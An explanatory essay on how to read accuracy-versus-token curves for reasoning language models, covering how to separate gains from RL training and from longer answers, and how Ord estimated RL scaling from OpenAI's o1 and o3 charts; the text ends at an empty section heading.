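# Reading reasoning-model progress as shifts in accuracy-versus-token curves

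## What an accuracy-versus-token curve shows that a single score does not

An accuracy-versus-token curve plots the share of a benchmark's questions that one language model gets right against the length of its answers. A single benchmark score is one point on this curve. The curves matter most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and usually get more questions right when they write more of it. The best-known example is the chart of the o1 model in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

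Length is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of one. According to an OpenAI help page, 100 tokens is roughly 75 English words, so a 16,000-token response is about 12,000 words. In a reasoning model, most of that is chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. Users often cannot see it, but they pay for it at the same rate as the rest of the output.

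Models learn to make good use of a chain of thought through reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts it towards the correct attempts. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model this way on competitive programming at ByteDance Seed, a Chinese AI laboratory. An attempt earned a reward of one if the program passed every test and zero if it failed any of them or ran past the length limit. The reward did not directly favour long answers, but the answers grew longer as training went on. Engineers save fixed copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which they can test separately.

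Many tests use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 15 problems for strong high-school students. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 11.1 of the 15 on average in 2024 with one attempt per problem, and 12.5 when the testers took the most common answer among 64 attempts. The 64 attempts used about 64 times as many tokens, so these curves usually show accuracy on a single attempt. Because any one attempt involves luck, testers run several and average the results. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) made ten attempts at each AIME problem in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. In *Budget Internalization*, a study from JetBrains Research, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) made 16 attempts at each of 60 problems for their detailed comparisons. They still reported an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way on mid-range scores, since 60 problems is a small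 sample even with repeated attempts. Testing two models on the same problems removes some of that uncertainty from the comparison.

### Why the token axis is logarithmic

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. This lets a chart cover a range from one thousand to sixty-four thousand tokens without squeezing the short answers into a corner. It also tends to turn the measured points into something close to a straight line, which has a simple formula:

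accuracy = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of percentage points that the model gains each time its tokens double. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 40% at 1,000 tokens and gains ten points per doubling would score 50% at 2,000 tokens, 60% at 4,000, 70% at 8,000 and 80% at 16,000. The first ten-point gain took 1,000 extra tokens and the last took 8,000. A straight line on this kind of chart therefore means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers easily mistake this for healthy, steady progress when costs are rising exponentially.

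The line cannot stay straight, because the invented model would then reach 100% at 64,000 tokens and an impossible 110% at 128,000. Over a wide enough range, the curve is a stretched S. It is flat where the model has too few tokens to finish, steep in the middle, and flat again as accuracy nears a ceiling it does not pass. That ceiling may be well below 100%, and a straight stretch in the middle of a chart gives little idea of where it is.

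### Three lines that look alike

A chart of accuracy against tokens can come from three different experiments, and its meaning depends on which one produced it.

The simplest experiment is to test one model under a token cap, a hard limit on how much it may generate, and then repeat the test with larger caps. Users can then see what accuracy to expect from this model if it has to stop by a given point. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, before giving it any further training. Its AIME accuracy was 9.2% under a cap of 8,000 tokens, 34.2% under 16,000 and 78.8% under 64,000. Much of the gain came from letting the model finish answers that the smaller caps had cut off. It hit the cap on 95% of its attempts at 8,000 tokens and on about 7% at 64,000.

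A tester can count those unfinished attempts as wrong, or interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer from what it has written so far, a method called budget forcing. At a cap of 4,000 tokens, forcing raised the same model's accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because the choice of procedure can change scores this much, a cap curve is hard to interpret unless its makers report which one they used. *LLM Complexity* (2026) describes a version of budget forcing in which the testers generate one reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens per problem, cut it at a series of shorter lengths, and ask for an answer at each cut. All the points for a problem then come from the same attempt, so the differences between them reflect the extra tokens rather than chance variation between attempts.

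Another weakness of caps is that a model may not come near them. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, models at a medium setting used between 7% and 20% of the tokens they were allowed. Raising a limit like that changes nothing, so the chart should show the tokens a model actually used, or they should at least be listed beside it. A given cap also hurts some models more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) imposed caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on six released models whose usual answers averaged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens. Models that wrote concisely when free to write at length tended to lose less accuracy under the caps, and this mattered more than how accurate they had been to begin with.

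Many released models also have an effort setting, which makes them reason for less or more time without a hard stop. Testing one model at each setting produces a different kind of line, which shows the accuracy users get and the length they pay for when the model ends its reasoning on its own. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open models scored 50.4% on AIME 2025 at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without tools. OpenAI plotted the AIME results against average answer length and found roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale for most tasks.

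Sun and colleagues found that an effort setting works more like a multiplier on the tokens a model would have used anyway than like a token budget, and that it applies even to easy questions the model already solves at low effort. Companies also train these settings differently. The gpt-oss models learned to respond to a keyword in their instructions, while the developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that overran a budget during training. "High" on one model may therefore use far more tokens than "high" on another, so a fair comparison has to use the token counts. A model can also do worse on some questions at higher effort even as its overall accuracy rises. When Sun and colleagues moved a model called Inkling from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved a net 16 more questions, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort.

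The third line, the training path, joins successive checkpoints of one RL run, each plotted at whatever answer length it uses. It is easily mistaken for the other two because it is often just as smooth. Zhang and colleagues drew one for their programming model and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average answer length. They describe this as an empirical regularity of their own training set-up, not a universal law. A training path is useful for following a run because it records the model's accuracy and answer length at each checkpoint.

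Each point on the path is a different model, though, so moving along it changes both the model's skill and its answer length. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 20% with answers of 10,000 tokens and a later one scores 30% with answers of 40,000. The early checkpoint might also reach 30% if it had 40,000 tokens, or it might gain nothing from them. If the later checkpoint were stopped at 10,000 tokens, it might do better than the early one because it reasons more efficiently, or worse because it tends to use long approaches that are only a quarter finished by then. We can't tell from the path which of these is true, because it shows each checkpoint at only one answer length.

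The only remedy is to test the same checkpoint at other lengths. On AIME, Qwen3.5-4B averages about 27,000 tokens per answer when it may use up to 64,000. A reader could not tell from its score at that length that its accuracy falls below 1% under a cap of 4,000. Testing a model past its usual length can be just as informative. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a checkpoint trained under a 4,000-token cap, deleted its final answers and made it continue reasoning. Its AIME accuracy did not change, even with up to 64,000 tokens available.

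### Two scores with several explanations

The same problem arises when comparing two released models. Suppose a company's older model, A, scores 50% on a benchmark and usually writes 4,000 tokens per answer. Its newer model, B, scores 70% and usually writes 16,000. To interpret the 20-point gain, we would also need A's accuracy at 16,000 tokens and B's at 4,000, but the company has published neither. The table gives four possibilities that fit the published scores.

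| What lies behind the gain | A at 4,000 (published) | A at 16,000 | B at 4,000 | B at 16,000 (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Longer reasoning | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Some of both | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| B can use tokens that A cannot | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 70% with longer answers. If the gain comes from better reasoning, B beats A by 20 points at either length, and its longer answers cost more without improving accuracy. A gain like this, at the same number of tokens, is an upward shift of the curve. If the gain comes from longer reasoning, the two models perform identically at both lengths, and A's users could have had the 70% by letting it write more.

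In the mixed case, the curve shifts up by ten points at either length, and the rest of the rise comes from the longer answers. The same improvement can be read horizontally. A needs 16,000 tokens to reach 60% and B needs 4,000, so the curve has shifted left by a factor of four.

The bottom row shows a different kind of progress, an extension of the range over which extra tokens help. A gains nothing beyond 4,000 tokens, while B keeps improving. B is no better than A at short answers, so the score rises only when the new model also gives longer answers.

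### The proposal

The proposal is to test several checkpoints from one RL run on the same problems at the same token budgets, and compare the resulting curves. If the model has improved, its curve moves up, moves left or keeps rising at larger token budgets. A change in how many tokens the model usually uses appears as movement along a curve.

Several researchers have argued for parts of this proposal. In early 2025, Forethought asked developers to show the whole curve and to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of cost, so that the models could be compared at the same cost. Ord came closest to the question about training. In the October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord asked how ten times as much RL would move a model's whole trend line, and expected it to go up or left. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time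 Compute*, Brown proposed replacing single-number benchmarks with curves of performance against computing power. The closest published version of the full proposal is from Zavidnyi and colleagues, who recommend that anyone who trains a model under a token cap report accuracy and answer length at several budgets.

Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have reached a similar view from work on AI agents, which use tools and take many steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares generations of models at matched budgets and recommends that others do the same. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the cybersecurity tasks that leading models could reliably complete from about two hours of skilled human work to about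 14. It also made the trend across a year of new models about 60% steeper. These budgets include the text an agent reads as well as what it writes, so the figures do not transfer to a chart of answer length. AISI's general point still applies to such a chart: a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A full comparison of five checkpoints at six budgets, with 16 attempts at each of 60 problems, requires 28,800 answers. Testers can instead generate one long trace per attempt, cut it at each budget, and force a short answer at each cut, which requires only 4,800 full traces. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the two methods agree only if the model does not plan around its budget. Someone with a week to finish a job starts it differently from someone with a day. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not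 trained on budget cues largely ignored a budget stated in the prompt, so the difference between the methods may be small for those models. Testers have to use the same method for every checkpoint.

The harder problem is that outsiders mostly have access only to the finished models, while developers have the checkpoints. Two releases from the same company may differ in their underlying model and training data as well as in the amount of RL, and Ord notes that comparing them would mean crediting RL with gains that came from elsewhere.

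## How to measure the shift between two curves, and when the gain can be divided

Take two checkpoints from one RL run. Let A₀(n) be the accuracy of the earlier checkpoint when it spends n tokens per answer, and A₁(n) the accuracy of the later one. The upward shift is the gain in percentage points at the same number of tokens:

upward shift at n tokens = A₁(n) − A₀(n)

For the leftward shift, let n₀(a) and n₁(a) be the number of tokens each checkpoint needs to reach an accuracy of a. The shift is the ratio between them:

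leftward shift at accuracy a = n₀(a) / n₁(a)

Measuring extension requires a threshold, because most curves flatten gradually and have no exact end. One workable rule is to find the greatest length at which doubling the tokens still adds at least two percentage points of accuracy. If that length is 8,000 tokens for the earlier checkpoint and 32,000 for the later one, the useful range has grown by a factor of four. The threshold has to be larger than the noise in the test, or the measured end of the range will depend on chance.

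*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported both shifts for a small open model. The paper's training method rewards a model for making progress during its reasoning as well as for a correct final answer. On AIME 2024, training raised accuracy by an average of about five points at the same number of tokens, and the version trained with RL matched the original model's accuracy with a fifth of the tokens. The curves show the accuracy of the most common answer among one to ten attempts, so the extra tokens went to more attempts rather than longer ones.

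### Parallel lines

The two shifts carry the same information when both curves are straight on a logarithmic axis and have the same slope. Suppose each checkpoint gains b points per doubling of its tokens:

A₀(n) = c₀ + b × log₂(n)

A₁(n) = c₁ + b × log₂(n)

The upward shift is then c₁ − c₀ at every length. To find the leftward shift, set both accuracies equal to a and subtract one equation from the other. This gives b × log₂(n₀/n₁) = c₁ − c₀, and therefore:

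leftward shift = 2^(upward shift / b)

If accuracy rises five points per doubling of tokens, an upward shift of ten points is equivalent to a leftward shift by a factor of 2², or four, at every accuracy. If accuracy rises two points per doubling, the same ten points are equivalent to a leftward shift by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A large reduction in tokens may therefore reflect a flat curve more than a large improvement in the model.

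Flat curves also make the leftward shift hard to measure. If accuracy rises ten points per doubling of tokens, a five-point error in one model's accuracy changes the estimated shift by a factor of 1.4. If accuracy rises one point per doubling, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of 32.

### Unequal slopes: a worked example

In practice, training may change the slope as well as the height of the curve. Suppose the two checkpoints have these accuracies, in percent:

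A₀(n) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(n/1,000)

A₁(n) = 30 + 30 × log₁₀(n/1,000)

The earlier checkpoint gains 20 points each time its tokens increase tenfold, and the later one gains 30. The earlier checkpoint usually writes 1,000 tokens per answer and the later one 10,000, so the benchmark score rises from 20% to 60%.

| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 20% | 40% |
| Later checkpoint | 30% | 60% |

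We can get from 20% to 60% by taking two steps in either order. If we first replace the earlier checkpoint with the later one at 1,000 tokens, we add 10 points, and lengthening the answers to 10,000 tokens then adds 30. In this order, training accounts for 10 of the 40 points. The published division of the gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model, uses this order. If we instead lengthen the earlier checkpoint's answers first, we add 20 points, and replacing it with the later checkpoint at 10,000 tokens adds another 20, so training accounts for 20 of the 40 points.

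Both calculations are correct. They differ because 10 of the points appear only when the model has both the extra training and the extra tokens. For example, training might have taught the model to check its work, which is of little use if it has no tokens left for checking. Writing S for the short length and L for the long one, the whole gain has three parts:

- training alone: A₁(S) − A₀(S) = 10 points
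- longer answers alone: A₀(L) − A₀(S) = 20 points
- the interaction: A₁(L) − A₁(S) − A₀(L) + A₀(S) = 10 points.

Medical researchers face the same problem in factorial trials, which assign patients to one treatment, another, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the same formula for the interaction between two treatments, using the response rates of the four groups.

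For straight lines, the interaction equals the difference in slope multiplied by the logarithm of L/S. Here that is 10 points per tenfold increase times one tenfold increase, or 10 points. If the lines are parallel, the interaction is zero and both orders give the same division. If the slopes differ, the interaction grows with the ratio of the two answer lengths, so the gain is harder to divide when a model starts to write much longer answers.

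The leftward shift in this example depends on the accuracy at which we measure it. The earlier checkpoint reaches 40% at 10,000 tokens and the later one at about 2,150, a shift by a factor of about 4.6. At 60%, they need 100,000 and 10,000 tokens, a factor of ten. If nobody has tested the earlier checkpoint beyond 10,000 tokens, the second estimate is less certain, because we have to assume that the line stays straight up to 100,000 tokens.

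The same difficulty arises in measuring progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training computing power to match o1 on three benchmarks. This gain is a leftward shift on a plot with training computing power on the horizontal axis. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, show why one such number can mislead. They found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing power than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. They therefore treat the efficiency gain as a function of computing power.

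The measured gain also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger modern models gains about 63% in efficiency per year when the reference is the LSTM. When the reference is a standard Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so its annual gain is zero. Reasoning curves with unequal slopes could create the same illusion of progress. In the worked example, a company could report a 4.6-fold leftward shift one year and a tenfold shift the next by raising its target accuracy from 40% to 60%, without further training the model.

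The training path through these two checkpoints, from 20% at 1,000 tokens to 60% at 10,000, rises by 40 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is steeper than either model's own curve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their log-linear path can help predict the accuracy gain from a target increase in reasoning tokens. This can work if the increase comes from further training. Letting the earlier checkpoint write ten times as much would add only 20 points.

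### Crossing curves and ceilings

Suppose instead that the earlier checkpoint scores 20% at 1,000 tokens and 60% at 16,000, while the later one scores 40% and 50%. The later checkpoint is 20 points better at the short length and 10 points worse at the long one, so the curves cross somewhere in between. Beyond that point the leftward shift falls below one, meaning the later checkpoint needs more tokens for the same accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues measured curves that cross this way after training under a token cap.

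It is better here to report the upward shift at each length and the approximate point where the curves cross than to give a single figure for the contribution of training. That figure would be plus 20 points or minus 10, depending on the order in which the changes are counted. The average, plus five, suggests a small general improvement, although the later model is clearly worse at 16,000 tokens.

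The leftward shift has no finite value at an accuracy that the earlier checkpoint never reaches. If the earlier checkpoint levels off at 50% and the later one reaches 70% at 16,000 tokens, n₀(70) does not exist. In a real test, we usually know only that the earlier checkpoint had not reached 70% by the largest budget tested. If that budget was 64,000 tokens, the leftward shift at 70% is more than a factor of four, provided that extra tokens never lower the earlier checkpoint's accuracy. How much larger the shift is, and whether it is finite, depends on whether the earlier checkpoint's curve is still rising, so testers should report both the bound and the slope at the end of that curve.

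### Percentage points and other scales

Upward shifts are hard to compare when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% at a short length and from 90% to 96% at a long one. The gain in percentage points is smaller at the long length, but training removes three-fifths of the errors there, compared with a fifth at the short length.

Log-odds are a common way to allow for this. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds and have no upper or lower limit. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%. In the example above, training multiplied the odds by 1.5 at the short length and by about 2.7 at the long one, so the interaction is negative in percentage points but positive in log-odds.

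The choice of scale can even make an interaction disappear. In the main worked example, training multiplies accuracy by exactly 1.5 at every length (A₁ = 1.5 × A₀). A tenfold increase in tokens from 1,000 doubles accuracy, and 20% × 1.5 × 2 is 60%. When we compare ratios, there is no interaction, and it makes no difference whether we apply training or the token increase first. The table gives training's share of the total gain on each scale, where we use logarithms to divide the ratios.

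| Scale | Training first | Longer answers first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Ratio of accuracies | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Log-odds | 30% | 45% | 38% |

The averages happen to agree closely here, but they can differ more for other curves. Ratios are not neutral either, because the interaction returns if we compare ratios of wrong answers instead of right ones.

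Walter and Belo point out that no interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes a similar point about differences and ratios. If two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Parallel accuracy curves are an example. If accuracy goes from 50% to 60% with either training or longer answers, and to 70% with both, the gains add up in points but don't multiply as ratios, because 50% × 1.2 × 1.2 is 72%.

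According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, rescaling the scores while preserving their order can remove any interaction except one whose lines cross. If the later checkpoint is better at short lengths and worse at long ones, this remains true whether the comparison uses percentage points, ratios or log-odds. A finding that two curves cross is therefore more robust to the choice of scale than a finding that one is steeper.

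The right scale depends on the claim. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) classifies relative frequencies as an absolute scale, which permits no rescaling. Accuracy is a relative frequency, so percentage points suit a claim about how many more questions a model gets right. A claim that training doubled a model's reasoning ability would need a separate argument that ability has a scale on which doubling makes sense.

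### Averaging the two orders

A natural compromise is to calculate the division in both orders and average the results. In the main example, this attributes 15 points to training and 25 to longer answers, splitting the interaction equally between them.

Analysts in other fields often divide a total change among its causes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) examines how to explain why a bank's new forecast differs from its last one. It shows that replacing the inputs one by one always accounts for the total change exactly, but that the amount credited to each input can depend heavily on the order. Averaging over every possible order removes this dependence and gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players achieves together.

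Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that single out this method:

- the contributions add up to the total
- the order in which the analyst removes the factors does not affect the result
- a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing
- the division is linear, so rescaling the outcome rescales every contribution by the same amount.

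The second property is the hardest to justify for reasoning models, because it treats training and longer answers symmetrically, while many practical questions put one before the other. A customer who already has the earlier model can ask it for longer answers today. For that customer, the relevant gain from training is the 20 points it adds after the answers are lengthened. For a customer who cannot afford longer answers, the relevant comparison is at 1,000 tokens, where training adds 10 points. If the answers grew longer only because of the RL, then without it the model would still score 20% with 1,000 tokens. In that sense training caused all 40 points, and the division only describes how it did so.

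Averaging can also give the same result for different kinds of progress. In the earlier example of models A and B, it assigns 10 points each to training and length in the mixed case, where either change helps by itself, and also in the case where only B can use the extra tokens, where neither change helps alone. Audoly and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an input that matters only in combination with another receives half of the joint effect.

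Another option is to compare the areas under the curves. Qu and colleagues measured the area between a model's curve and perfect accuracy up to a given token budget, then divided it by that budget. A lower number means the model uses its tokens more effectively up to that budget. They compared two checkpoints of DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model whose developers trained it first with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, then with one of about 16,000. Accuracy and answer length both rose in the second stage, but the earlier checkpoint did better on the area measure at nearly every budget because it made faster progress per token.

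An area measure uses the whole curve, but the result depends on the token range and the scale of the token axis. In the worked example, the average upward shift between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens is 15 points on a log axis, which weights every doubling equally. On a linear axis, which weights every token equally, longer lengths count for more and the average is 16.8 points.

### The test a laboratory would need

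A laboratory can measure the scores that developers rarely publish by testing checkpoints from a whole training run, starting with the base model before RL, at the same token budgets. The budgets should cover the usual answer length of every checkpoint and continue until the curves flatten, if the laboratory can afford it.

Several studies have tested parts of such a grid. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* covers a range of caps, but for separate released models rather than checkpoints from one run. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different token caps and tested each one twice, once with its training cap and once with a fixed cap of 4,096 tokens. In both tests, accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving at a training cap of 256 tokens, while accuracy on less familiar problems continued to rise with larger training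 caps. A larger test budget could explain the rise when the training and test caps increase together, but not when the test cap is fixed.

Everything except the checkpoint and the budget should stay the same across the grid, including the base model, the problems, the prompts, the sampling settings, and the program that marks the answers. The testers also need one rule for unfinished answers, since using budget forcing on only one checkpoint could look like an upward shift. Running the whole grid both with and without forcing would be more informative, because it would help separate better reasoning from finishing within the budget more often.

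For each combination, the laboratory should report:

- accuracy, with its uncertainty
- the average number of tokens the model actually used
- the share of answers that reached the cap.

If one checkpoint uses 6,000 tokens under a 16,000-token cap and another uses 14,000, the difference between their scores is not the upward shift at equal tokens. The cut-off rate, the share of attempts that hit the cap, helps show whether the test has reached the end of the curve. When Zavidnyi and colleagues set a cap of 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B hit it on none of its GPQA Diamond attempts but on 45% of its attempts at LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench could therefore keep improving well past the largest budget tested.

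The grid also needs enough problems to measure the interaction, which combines the errors of four scores. If those errors were independent and each score were uncertain by ten points either way, the interaction would be uncertain by 20 points either way, twice its size in the worked example. Using the same problems throughout should reduce the uncertainty, but Walter and Belo note that even clinical trials with this design are often too small to detect interactions. Once the testers have found an interaction, breaking the results down by difficulty may help explain it. *LLM Complexity*, for instance, gives a separate accuracy for each type and size of problem.

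A lucky training run or a favourable choice of checkpoint could also look like a shift in the curve. To guard against this, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated their main mathematics runs with three random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices made in training. They tested both the final checkpoint of each run and the one that had scored best on a validation set.

A laboratory that did all this could measure the interaction precisely, but it would still have no factual basis for assigning it to training or to longer answers, because the interaction disappears if either change is removed. The clearest way to report the worked example is to give 10 points for training alone, 20 for longer answers alone and 10 more for combining them. Anyone who wants only two numbers has to choose a rule for dividing the last 10 points.

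Testing more checkpoints does not avoid that choice. Suppose a third checkpoint, halfway through training, has the curve 25 + 25 × log₁₀(n/1,000). For each half of the run, we could average the results from the two orders, then add the two averages. This attributes 12.5 points to training if the halfway checkpoint still writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and 17.5 points if it already writes 10,000. The run starts and ends with the same models and scores in both cases.

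## OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts: comparing the returns to training and to thinking time

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. The left plot shows accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the right plot shows it against test-time compute, which the model uses while it works on an answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. In each plot, accuracy climbs in a roughly straight line.

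The right-hand plot shows o1's accuracy as it spends more time thinking, so it resembles the accuracy-versus-token curve of one model. The left-hand plot follows o1 through training, and each point is a different checkpoint. OpenAI did not state how many tokens those checkpoints spent per answer in the text of its announcement or of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper with a similar figure. If the answers grew longer during training, some of the rise in the left-hand plot may come from the extra tokens rather than from an upward shift of the curve.

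### How Ord compared the slopes

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used the plots to work out how much extra RL has the same effect as a given increase in thinking time. Ord judged that each axis covers a factor of about 100. The revised text, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a later version of the figure with relative compute numbers on the axes, which confirm this estimate.

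Ord also examined a chart from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1. The chart uses a different version of AIME and follows o1's training over three tenfold increases in RL compute and o3's over one more. The table gives Ord's approximate readings from all three plots and the slope each implies.

| Plot | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
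| o1, test-time compute | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 |

The training lines are about half as steep as the test-time line, so the same gain in accuracy takes about twice as many tenfold increases in training compute. Ord concluded that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% requires either 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the tokens.

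These are round numbers. A gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times the RL compute at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and about 7,400 times at 15.5 points. Measuring the slopes in log-odds instead of percentage points gives multiples of about 11,000 and 4,500 for the two training plots. Ord's 10,000 is therefore a fair summary of these lines on either scale, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

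More evidence supports the test-time slope than the training slope. Ord found a similar rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Some other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or rise more slowly. Ord's only evidence for the training slope was OpenAI's AIME charts.

### How longer answers could produce the training slope

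We can work out how much the missing token counts matter. Suppose accuracy depends on RL compute C and answer length n like this:

accuracy = c + r × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(n)

Here r is the upward shift from a tenfold increase in RL compute, and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens. If answers become m times longer with each tenfold increase in RL compute, the training plot rises by r + b × log₁₀(m) points. The o1 plots give 16.5 for this total and 30 for b, but they don't give m. The table shows three possibilities.

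| Growth in answer length per tenfold RL compute | Gain from longer answers | Upward shift | Increase in tokens with the same effect as ten times the RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 16.5 points | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 9 points | 7.5 points | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 times | about 16.5 points | about 0 points | none |

All three rows fit the published plot. In the last row, training adds almost nothing at a fixed answer length, and nearly all of the rise comes from o1 writing more. The calculation assumes that early checkpoints gained as much from extra tokens as the finished model did. If they gained less, part of the rise would come from training extending the range over which extra tokens improve accuracy.

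Ord reads the last checkpoint's score as about 66% on the training plot, and o1's score as about 80% at the end of the test-time plot. If these are the same model, it was using about a third of the maximum test-time compute when OpenAI measured it for the training plot. The answer lengths of the earlier checkpoints are still unknown.

### Comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5 at the same accuracy

OpenAI has also published charts of accuracy against tokens for pairs of released models, which avoid this problem. On the chart for o1 and o3, Ord measured a horizontal gap of about a factor of three, so o3 needed about a third of the tokens to reach the same accuracy. The o3 launch chart suggests that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and Ord's rule predicts this leftward shift for that increase.

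If a line rises 30 points per tenfold increase, shifting it left threefold is equivalent to shifting it up about 14 points, which is nearly all of the 15.5 to 16.5 points in the training plots. Taken at face value, this suggests that answer lengths grew little during training and that the training plots mostly show a real upward shift.

Comparing the released models accounts for tokens but does not isolate the effect of RL, because o1 and o3 may also differ in other ways. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more compute than o1, but the paper does not report how much of it went into RL. For one of the paper's tests, OpenAI used a later version of o3 with more recent training data. If other improvements produced part of the threefold shift, RL produced less of it, and longer answers could explain more of the gains in the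 training plots, which follow the RL training but omit token counts.

Ord found another roughly threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. This is weaker evidence for the rule because Ord had no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute and wrote only that the gap would fit another tenfold increase.

A constant factor of three also requires the curves to be roughly parallel, and on some tests they are not. In a later discussion of METR's results for AI agents, Ord noted that the curve for o1-preview, an early version of o1, lay below the others, but the curves for OpenAI's other models crossed. Another participant replied that these curves come from stopping an agent partway through a larger budget, so they may understate what the agent could do if it planned for a small budget from the start.

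### The cost of another GPT-sized step

Ord projects that RL alone would need about a million times more compute, or six tenfold increases, to deliver an improvement like those between successive generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each of those steps took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Jones and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that matching the gain from 100 times the training compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, which gives Ord's six.

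Small changes in the slopes change this result a lot. The millionfold increase falls to about 280,000-fold if the o1 readings aren't rounded, and would fall to a thousandfold if a better training method doubled the slope of the RL line. The exchange rate between inference and pre-training is uncertain too, because Jones obtained it from AI systems that play board games.

Ord illustrated a millionfold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 specialised chips. xAI would have to replace each chip with five data centres, each the size of the one that holds all 200,000, and training would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

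RL had been a good investment until then because companies started from so little of it. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, so total training compute grows by only about 9%. The table continues the example, assuming that each step cuts the tokens needed for a given accuracy by two-thirds. A step then saves compute overall if answering users without it would have taken more than the break-even amount in the last column. All amounts are multiples of pre-training compute.

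| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Break-even inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.135 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 1.35 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 13.5 |

A chart from xAI's July 2025 launch suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. In October 2025, Ord therefore thought companies might get one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November revision allowed for another jump or two, from 10 or 100 times more RL.

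### Thin data and better algorithms

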